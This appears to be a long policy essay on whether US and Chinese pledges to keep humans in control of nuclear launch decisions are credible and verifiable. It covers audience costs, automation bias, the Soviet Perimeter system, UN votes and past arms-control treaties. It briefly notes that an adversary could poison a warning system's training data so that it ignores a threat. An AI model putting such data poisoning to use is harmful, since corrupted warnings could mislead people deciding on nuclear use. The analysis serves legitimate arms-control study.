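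These experiments tested threats, and none tested a broken promise of restraint. The result on vague threats may still be relevant. If leaders can win approval with tough but empty talk, perhaps they can also win it with high-minded but empty talk. In that case, Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control would bring him some credit at home at little risk.

The larger difficulty is that people can't punish what they don't know about. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. If China automated part of its nuclear command, its newspapers would not report it. Foreign newspapers might, but the government could block the reports or call them slander. The officers and officials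 who knew would mostly be the ones who had built or approved the system.

Breaking the promise might hurt Xi more abroad. For years China has presented itself to developing countries as the responsible power on AI. Good evidence that it had let a machine make a nuclear decision would damage that claim, if foreign governments believed the evidence.

### The price of breaking Lima or Shenzhen

Biden left office about two months after affirming the Lima sentence. Audience costs fall on the leader who gave his word, and Trump didn't give his in Lima. He could even present dropping the commitment as correcting his predecessor. Patell and Guest call the general problem a type shift: in most models of costly signals, a government's aims stay fixed, but in practice leaders are replaced or change their minds. Of the two leaders who affirmed the sentence, only Xi is still in a position to break his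 word, so the arrangement is lopsided.

The Shenzhen promise involves Trump more directly but is hardly more binding, because the public knows of it only through Bessent. If Trump later approved an autonomous weapon, he could say that Bessent had paraphrased loosely, and nothing on the public record would show otherwise.

Trump is not immune to audience costs. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019), an experiment on political polarization, found that voters of both parties imposed equal audience costs on him. As in Levy's study, an excuse reduced the penalty, in this case the claim that he had acted in America's interest. Trump can't run for president again, so breaking the promise would mostly hurt him by weakening his position in Washington and damaging his legacy.

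Secrecy reduces the expected penalty further. If a breach has a 10% chance of becoming public, and exposure lowers the president's approval by Levy's 12 points, the expected loss is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 points. If the president also has a good excuse and the penalty falls to 2 points, the expected loss is 0.2. These figures are only illustrative, because approval in a hypothetical invasion is a poor measure of what a president would lose over a weapons programme. The proportions are more informative, since at a 10% chance of exposure the penalty has to be ten times as large as the gain from cheating to deter anyone.

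A broken promise is more likely to be exposed in the United States than in China, because reporters, whistleblowers and opposition politicians all have reasons to look for one. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models politicians and the media as sources of information that aren't fully reliable, because politicians have their own motives and the media are noisy and may be biased. From January 2027, Trump will face a Congress that his party doesn't control. Its committees will be more eager to investigate him, but his supporters will have more reason to dismiss the findings.

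Breaking the promise is therefore somewhat riskier for an American president than for a Chinese one, and both governments presumably know this. Beijing thus has slightly more reason to believe Washington than Washington has to believe Beijing.

### What would raise the price

If the current statements aren't costly enough as signals, the two governments could attach other costs to them. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveys the options. It draws on later scholarship to add two types of costly signal to Fearon's original pair.

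| Type | When the government pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification, accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
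| Reducible costs | At once, with some money back depending on what it does later | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI systems |

Patell and Guest go through the same four types and are sceptical of sunk and installment costs when the stakes are very high. In their argument, being believed is worth *R* to a restrained government and *A* to an aggressive one. A cost *c* identifies the restrained government only if that government would bear it and the aggressive one wouldn't, so *c* has to be greater than *A* but no more than *R*. That is impossible if *A* is larger than *R*, which it will be if an aggressive government, once trusted, gets everything the restrained one gets plus the chance to exploit its rival.

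This objection is much weaker for nuclear launch, where a government would gain little by cheating, than for autonomous weapons and advanced models.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising kinds, because they give a government a material reason to keep its word without relying on voters or foreign opinion. To support a promise of human control, a government could spend heavily on communications that could survive an attack, so that leaders had longer to decide. It would pay at once, but get the full benefit only if it continued to leave the decision to a person. But a rival might see the same spending as preparation to fight a nuclear war.

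Several other steps would make the existing statements costlier:

- Both governments could publish the Shenzhen understanding in matching readouts, which would remove the excuse that an official had misspoken.
- Congress could put the American half into law. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues for legislation requiring a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, though she considers it insufficient alone. A law would also reduce the problem of changing presidents, because a successor would have to repeal it or be caught breaking it.
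- The militaries could agree on procedures for encounters between autonomous systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Officers who train for years on shared procedures are an audience that would notice if their own side dropped them.
- Each government could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the commitment. Patell and Guest consider this for a much larger promise and admit that it lies well outside normal policy. It would also need someone whom both sides trusted to decide whether a breach had occurred.

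China has no close equivalent of the second step. Its legislature could pass a similar law, but the party controls the legislature and the courts, so the law would restrain Xi only if other leaders could already restrain him.

CSET warns that sending a costly signal convincing enough to persuade a rival can reveal secrets, and that the rival may still misread the signal if it doesn't understand the technology. It recommends that officials rehearse such signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them with competitors as well as allies. The AI dialogue would be a reasonable place for those discussions with China, because an American negotiator could ask what evidence China would find convincing.

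## What would human control require, and could the other side check it?

The United States and China would have to agree on what evidence of human control should show before an American negotiator could ask China for it. A leader who gives a launch order has only limited control if everything he knows about the attack came from software. Fuller control would also require that people can question the warning, have time to do so, and can refuse or cancel the order.

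An outsider could check very little of this directly. That matters more for the warnings and advice that come before the final decision than for the decision itself, which both governments have good reasons to keep for themselves.

### From sensor to launch

A nuclear launch has roughly six steps, and AI could enter every one of them while a person still formally decides.

| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
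|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites and radar pick up heat or movement | Filtering the raw signals |
| Warning | Operators decide whether the signal is a missile | Classifying the object and raising the alarm |
| Assessment | Commanders judge whether an attack is real, and how large | Combining reports into a single probability |
| Advice | The leader hears the options | Drawing up the options and ranking them |
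| Order | The leader chooses and proves his identity | Recommending a choice |
| Execution | Crews receive the order and launch | Routing the order and assigning targets |

The Lima sentence covers at most the last two steps. The broader formula that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022 covers every step in the table, though officials could argue about which actions count as "critical".

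Suppose a satellite picks up hot spots over a rival's missile fields. One program classifies them as five missiles. Another combines this with radar data and reports a 97% chance of an attack, and a third lists four responses with an immediate strike at the top. The president has six minutes and picks the first option, so a human makes the decision even though nobody has examined the evidence.

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects every real attack but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so any single alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. But the president in this example would probably take the 97% at face value.

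If a second, independent system had the same error rate, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so two alarms together would be about 99% likely to mean an attack. But two systems with similar software and training data may make the same mistakes. If half of the first system's false alarms also set off the second, two alarms together would mean an attack only about 2% of the time. Someone in real control of the decision would need to know whether systems that give the same answer could all be wrong for the same reason.

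These error rates are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that developers have little data for training such systems or measuring their accuracy. A system that does well in simulations may therefore fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis.

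### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much. The 1983 false alarm ended well because Petrov doubted his computer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that the next officer in his position may trust the machine.

Some people are more prone to trusting AI too much than others. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a security-themed identification task and offered them help from a human or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for officers, a short course on AI might do more harm than no course.

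The bias can also enter before anyone sees a warning. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their nuclear readiness during a NATO exercise. Humans made every decision in that episode, but the program had made their fears seem like objective estimates.

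Time pressure makes all of this worse. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. If officials need 8 minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and crews need 10 to receive an order and launch, the leader has 12 minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, which on the same assumptions would leave no time to decide.

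AI could give the leader more time. If it cut detection and confirmation from 8 minutes to 3, the leader would have 17 minutes instead of 12, and 2 minutes instead of none in the submarine case. Some scholars favour AI in early warning for this reason, and because it might make fewer mistakes than tired people watching a screen. But the leader benefits only if the military gives him the extra minutes, and planners might instead use them to launch sooner.

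Speed can also remove the chance to correct an error. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city by a nuclear weapon could not be undone.

### Perimeter, the half-automatic system

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. By Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it worked as follows:

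1. Someone switched the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
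5. The officer decided whether to launch.

Perimeter would arguably satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human officer decided whether to use nuclear weapons. But machines determined that an attack had happened, that the leaders were dead, and that the officer now had the authority. His choice would have depended on all three being right, and he could have done little to check them from inside a bunker.

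One argument for such a system is that a leader who is confident his forces can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need something similar, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave so little time to respond. Few other scholars have agreed. Even those who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces mostly want a person to choose the targets and decide whether to use the weapons.

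### Would automating a launch pay?

A government might automate nuclear launch decisions to intimidate others as well as to defend itself. A human who threatens nuclear war may back down, but a computer programmed to launch would do so however destructive the war would be. Automation might therefore make the government's threats more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. All participants first read a version in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read one with an explicit nuclear threat. In some cases Putin had ordered the military to carry it out, and in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The table shows how responses to the automated and ordinary threats differed.

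| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public | About 12 points higher | Lower: 20% "strongly opposed" defiance, against 11% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, milder wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 UK members of Parliament | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

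The milder wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant. They thought the automated threat no more likely to lead to nuclear use, but were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automated threat gave them a better excuse to back down.

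The incentive to automate therefore seems real but limited. It is probably smaller in practice than in the experiment, because a real government would have to convince its rival that the system was switched on, whereas respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed it.

A government that automates to frighten its rival has to make the automation public, so the rival doesn't need inspectors to discover it. Secret automation is more likely when a government fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, and outsiders learned how it worked only after the Cold War.

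### American rules

The most specific American rule is in the October 2024 framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum on AI. It bans agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to "initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". Agencies can get waivers from some of the framework's other requirements but not from this ban (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).

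Like the 2022 formula, the rule covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it also applies to a decision to stop using them. But requiring a human in the loop does not require a human to do the work. The framework also permits intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they give the reader sufficient warning. An analyst could pass such a report to superiors with the right label, and a president might read it in a crisis.

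In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence act to state a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A statement of policy creates no penalty, so this one is weaker than the law that Guerra and others have proposed.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The memorandum was a separate document, and it is unclear whether his administration still applies the framework. But the administration has repeated the commitment behind it. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the UN on 31 October on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, restates the 2022 formula almost word for word. On paper, the American position under Trump is still broader than what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, although the statement renews a promise to allies and the UN rather than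 an understanding with China.

### Chinese statements

China doesn't appear to have published anything as specific. Its officials talk mainly about military AI in general. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told a UN committee in October that military AI could pose risks to strategic security. He repeated China's usual principles but didn't mention nuclear command.

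The following month the government issued a white paper on arms control, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in English. Its introduction groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as emerging fields that need security governance. The paper states policy for other governments to read and is a poor guide to what a Chinese launch officer may do.

In 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Taken at face value, that promise gives Chinese leaders more time to decide than American ones, because they could wait until an enemy weapon had exploded. However, the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe work on an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. If those reports are right, a Chinese leader will come to depend on sensors and software much as an American president does, and the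 steps before the decision to launch will matter more than they used to.

Little is publicly known about how far China's military has put AI into these systems. One reason to expect caution is that the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself, so its leaders have a political motive to keep launch authority away from software and junior officers.

### The UN votes

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming human control and oversight and explaining how they put it into practice. They also cited the Lima statement and called for more declarations like it.

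Neither the United States nor China, which had made the Lima statement, voted for the resolution. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December, along with a broader one on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the earlier vote counts in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

| Resolution | Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | United States | China |
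|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution on nuclear command. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the issue among themselves first, and that Pakistan thought the text did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their systems.

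The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution gave too little weight to the potential benefits of AI. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has dismantled its weapons. The Western governments presumably had other uses in mind, most obviously early warning. If so, both Washington and Beijing want to keep AI available for the first four launch steps in the table above.

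When Mexico's delegate introduced the draft, he or she stressed that it created no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025), so fear of inspectors can't explain the votes. RSIS thinks the nuclear states wanted to avoid even the expectations that a non-binding text can create. That seems right for the United States, which restated its own commitment in the speech explaining its vote. It opposed the broader resolution after voting for a similar one in 2024. By Klare's account, American diplomats now saw it as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

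The votes are therefore weak evidence that either government wants to automate a launch, but they do show that both governments will say something to each other that they won't accept from other countries.

Some supporters of the resolution had doubts about it too. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said the text did not deal with what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition for a compromise that the nuclear states still did not support.

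The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in autumn 2026, but it is unclear how the two governments voted on any new text. In December 2026, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Why direct proof is unlikely

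Arms inspectors mostly count things, such as missiles on a base, but a launch centre that waits for a human decision can look exactly like one that doesn't. Engineers could also install different software an hour after the inspectors left.

A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its launch software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Its rival could then detect a later change without reading the software. But the rival would have to know that the fingerprint came from the software running in the bunkers, and that no second system could send a launch order. Routine updates would change the fingerprint too.

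Inspection would also endanger the host, because anyone who studied a nuclear command system closely enough to confirm that a human controls it would learn how to disrupt it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose to do so in a tense crisis. In one scenario, 11–21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A government that has read those results would be reluctant to let a rival inspect its system.

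Inspectors with perfect access to the software could confirm that an officer has to press a button, but not that he feels free to refuse.

### What partial measures could show

Publishing doctrine is the easiest measure, and the one the Assembly asked for. A government could state who has to confirm a warning, whether two different kinds of sensor must agree, and whether an AI assessment alone can raise the alert level. A government could also publish such rules and ignore them. But thousands of officers would know the published version, so a secret change would create more potential witnesses, at least in a country where witnesses can talk.

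The two militaries could also compare failures. Each has presumably had false alarms, and each would benefit from knowing what caused the other's. But describing how a sensor fails also shows how to deceive it. Officials could reduce this risk by starting with retired systems or civilian examples. Such exchanges would reveal little about either side's current software, but officers who have studied several convincing false alarms may be better at recognizing the next one.

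Exercises would come closer to testing what people do. One side could invite observers to watch a crew receive a false warning with a high AI confidence score and see whether anyone challenged it. But the host would choose its best crew and rehearse, so the observers would learn how the system works under favorable conditions. Regular drills would still be worth running, even without observers, because they give officers practice in challenging AI warnings.

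Finally, a government could demonstrate a physical barrier, such as a switch that two people must turn by hand before any launch signal can pass. Hardware is easier to examine than software, and engineers can't change it remotely. A demonstration on a mock-up would show that the barrier works, but not that every real launch centre has one.

All of these would make cheating harder to hide, but probably only slightly. The detection formula for repeated games implies that fear of retaliation alone won't sustain a promise if a rival can rarely detect violations.

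### Is verification necessary here?

Self-interest could support a promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions. Under most arms agreements, a side that cheats gains something the other lacks, such as extra missiles. A leader who secretly let software decide on a launch would mainly be risking his own country and giving up his most important power. On this view, each government can trust the other's promise because both have a selfish reason to keep it.

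The argument is persuasive for the final decision in peacetime but weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders to a surprise attack, which was roughly the problem Perimeter was meant to solve.

It hardly applies to warning, assessment and advice. A military that uses AI for these tasks gains speed and perhaps accuracy, and its leaders don't feel that they have given up control. They may also fail to notice if officers gradually stop checking the results. Each government therefore has reason to care about the other's mistakes as well as its honesty, since a false alarm in Beijing could lead China to destroy American cities even if everyone there was keeping the promise.

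So the wider promise needs checking more than the Lima sentence does, but it is also harder to check. If the two governments can agree on only one measure, a shared rule about warning would probably be worth more than further proof that a person gives the order. For instance, each could declare that it will not raise its nuclear alert level based on an AI assessment alone, then practise the rule in exercises that the other side can watch.

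## Which superpower declarations were followed by binding treaties?

In October 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in January 1967 they signed a treaty banning it, although neither could look inside the other's satellites. Treaties also followed declarations on nuclear war, biological weapons and climate. But the declaration on nuclear war probably did little to bring about its treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty.

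We can compare these cases by asking whether both sides already wanted the outcome, whether either could detect a breach, who turned the statement into a legal text, and how long that took.

| Declaration | Did both want the outcome? | Could either see a breach? | Who wrote the treaty? | Time to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | Mostly | A large deployment, but not a single weapon | A UN committee, from US and Soviet drafts | 3 years 3 months |
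| A nuclear war cannot be won, 1985 | Yes, but they disagreed about missiles | Yes, with inspectors | US and Soviet delegations | 2 years |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Only the United States | Hardly | A disarmament conference in Geneva | 2 years 4 months |
| US–China climate targets, 2014 | Largely | Mostly | UN climate negotiators | 1 year 1 month |

### Bombs in orbit

By 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was hinting that rockets able to bring cosmonauts home could also drop bombs anywhere on Earth. The United States was willing to ban such weapons, but only as part of a general disarmament treaty that included launch inspections.

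*The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, describes how President John F. Kennedy changed this position. When Canada proposed a separate ban in spring 1962, a committee of US officials advised against it because it included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether they had considered a "declaratory" ban, in which each side would state its intentions and monitor the other with its own equipment. They had not studied the idea properly, so he told them to do so.

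On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He added that it would not hesitate to follow if the Soviets did, so this first statement was loosely conditional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that a ban would hamper military space programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviets develop an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy overruled them in early October. Two weeks later an American official approached the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but the Soviets replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

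A year later the Soviets dropped that demand. By then the two governments had come close to war over Cuba and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union had also begun to benefit from its own spy satellites, so it had less reason to attack American ones. Moscow had also worried about inspection. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) recounts a private conversation in September 1963 in which a Soviet diplomat said his government had been "very wary" of it, and the State Department's Raymond Garthoff told him that Washington would not insist on it. Soon afterwards, on 19 September, Gromyko publicly offered to ban the weapons.

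### Why Washington accepted a declaration first

Kennedy's senior officials met on 8 October 1963 to decide how to answer. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, records that Gromyko wanted something as close to a formal agreement as possible. Secretary of State Dean Rusk planned to tell him that the United States had "too many constitutional problems" for that.

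The main problem was Congress. The Senate had approved the test ban treaty only two weeks earlier, and William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, knew of concern in Congress that the administration was rushing. Rusk worried that quick agreements on minor matters might create an illusion of progress while the two governments remained at odds over Berlin, Laos and Vietnam. Kennedy was doubtful about anything that looked like an executive agreement and thought a UN resolution would avoid trouble with Congress.

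A declaration was also easier to withdraw from than a treaty. Foster wanted a right to review the arrangement and withdraw, because there would be no inspections. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department replied that this right mattered less if the two sides were only declaring their intentions. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, they settled on an American statement that would leave room to reopen the question of verification and to withdraw if necessary.

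Officials also decided that the two governments would exchange their statements in advance but not make them identical. The State Department's lawyer had warned against identical statements, and a general wondered whether Congress might regard even the exchange as an agreement. The White House apparently did not have these concerns about the nearly identical AI items of September 2026.

Nitze suggested telling Congress that the resolution was not an obligation. Rusk advised against it because the Soviets would use the same argument. Rusk wanted Washington to see the statement as weak but Moscow to see it as strong. The minutes paraphrase him as saying that they were "starting at the bottom of the ladder of 'obligations'" and would see how far up they went.

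On 17 October 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament*, by acclamation. The resolution "welcomes the expressions" of the two governments' intention not to put nuclear weapons in space and calls on all states to refrain from doing so. Porteous writes that it committed the two governments, but the text doesn't go that far. According to a document since declassified by the NRO, the agency behind America's spy satellites, the US ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, described the resolution as existing American policy, dating from Gilpatric's speech.

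### From resolution to treaty

The resolution remained a declaration for more than two years. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked for talks on a treaty, and on 16 June both governments submitted drafts. According to *Outer Space Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space. The Americans accepted the wider scope. A UN legal subcommittee worked through most of the text within months, and the two governments settled the remaining disputes privately. After the committee agreed on a draft, Johnson said that it "puts in treaty form" the resolution on bombs in orbit.

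Article IV keeps most of the resolution's wording but makes the commitment binding, because the parties "undertake" not to place the weapons in orbit. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0, and it took effect in October 1967.

By then the objections of 1963 had weakened. The administration no longer feared the Senate, the two governments had lived with the declaration for more than two years without obvious trouble, and the treaty included the right to withdraw that Foster had wanted. There was also a UN committee whose job was to write space law. The United States and China have no equivalent for AI, and their trade officials lead the current dialogue.

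### How Washington judged verification

Verification mattered more under a binding treaty, but American equipment had not improved enough to make it reliable. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on Johnson administration files, reports that officials were confident they could detect a launch and track a satellite, but thought it might be impossible to identify a disguised weapon inside one. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs said the United States could not verify whether an object in orbit carried such a weapon, although they accepted the treaty.

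The administration answered that it didn't need to find every bomb. A single weapon would not upset the strategic balance, and a militarily useful system would need many satellites and a large supporting organization, which would be very hard to hide. In 1963, when few objects were in orbit, Kennedy's science adviser had similarly said that there would be "a reason to worry" if 100 to 500 appeared.

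The United States did not want foreign inspectors near its satellites either. Its negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access became a requirement.

The Americans could tolerate a small undetected breach in orbit because a government would have needed dozens of orbital bombs to gain an advantage. This reasoning is hard to apply to human control of nuclear weapons, since one automatic launch system could start a war.

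Detecting a possible breach also did not mean the United States would call it one. Two days before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a circuit. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced such tests in November 1967 and argued that they were legal because no warhead had been aboard, the vehicle had not made a full orbit, and the treaty did not ban development. State Department officials argued internally that nothing in the text limited it to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The Space Review attributes this mainly to the need for Soviet cooperation on a nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Buono writes that the Soviets abandoned the weapon within two decades and never put a live warhead in orbit.

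In 2024 Jake Sullivan said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and Putin denied it. Porteous points out that the Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes in *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* that tracking can identify an object in orbit but can't verify what it carries.

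### Did either side want the weapons?

Orbital bombs had few strong supporters in Washington. Gilpatric said stationing them was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future, and intelligence analysts estimated in 1962 that they would have minimal military value in the near term. Missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate. But the Joint Chiefs thought orbital weapons might soon become competitive, and the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that they could strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. The Soviets were already developing a partial-orbit weapon. Both governments mostly wanted the ban, but some officials on each side wanted to keep orbital weapons as an option.

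The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer because the two governments accepted the same words while wanting different outcomes. Both supported a 1961 General Assembly resolution calling for such a treaty. The State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* explains that Washington thought the resolution allowed a planned NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany, while Moscow insisted that any treaty had to rule that force out. They signed the treaty in July 1968, six and a half years after the resolution. The United States and China could similarly disagree about what words such as "control" and "involved" require for AI, and officials might discover this only when they tried to write a treaty.

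### The 1985 statement and the INF Treaty

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and issued a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by mid-1991.

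The order of events makes it doubtful that the sentence did much to produce the treaty:

- December 1979: NATO decides to deploy new American missiles in Europe and offers the Soviets talks.
- November 1981: Reagan proposes that neither side have any missiles of this kind.
- November 1983: the American missiles begin to arrive, and the Soviets walk out of the talks.
- March 1985: negotiations resume, and Gorbachev takes office.
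- November 1985: the two leaders issue the Geneva statement.
- October 1986: their summit in Reykjavik fails, mainly because of Reagan's plan for defences against missiles.
- February 1987: Gorbachev agrees to a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles.
- December 1987: they sign the treaty.

The negotiations and the basic American proposal came before the Geneva statement. Reagan had been using the sentence in it since 1982, so only Gorbachev's agreement was new. The clearest breakthrough was Gorbachev's decision to stop making a missile deal depend on limits to Reagan's defence plan. The Geneva sentence has nothing to do with that decision. He had stronger reasons for it, including the cost of the arms race and the American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes.

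The statement might have helped Gorbachev persuade his generals that numerical superiority was pointless, which would have been useful because the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. The joint statement also endorsed "the idea of an interim INF agreement". If any of the text helped the negotiators, it was more likely this passage, because it named the subject of the treaty.

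The personal contact at Geneva may have mattered more than either passage. The famous sentence seems to have accompanied the treaty more than it helped to cause it. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen in 2026, when nothing comparable to the earlier missile talks was under way.

The INF Treaty had much better verification than the Outer Space Treaty. Missiles and their bases are easier to count than warheads hidden in satellites, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their territory. The United States still left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

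### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its biological research to defence. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to nuclear deterrence, and that poorer states might copy them. Nixon hoped other countries would follow but did not wait for a Soviet promise, so his announcement was a reciprocal unilateral measure, a step one state takes alone while inviting others to match it.

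Nixon also endorsed a British draft treaty. The Soviets had wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 they accepted a separate treaty on biological ones. That August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts in Geneva. They had done the same with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, when the Soviets declined to submit a joint document, according to the State Department's history of its arms control agency. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

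Nixon's decision probably helped produce the treaty. The British draft would have had little chance if the United States had wanted to keep its weapons, and the Soviet Union changed its position sixteen months after his announcement. Judged by whether a treaty followed, the decision was a success, and the treaty came faster than the ban on bombs in orbit.

But the Soviet Union cheated almost from the start. A year or so after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked civilian but developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its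 existence in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention was binding, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret weapons programme. It had no inspectors, and a government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even a visit might have settled little, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, despite Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Once the programme was exposed, the treaty still gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for pressing Moscow, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let them visit some sites.

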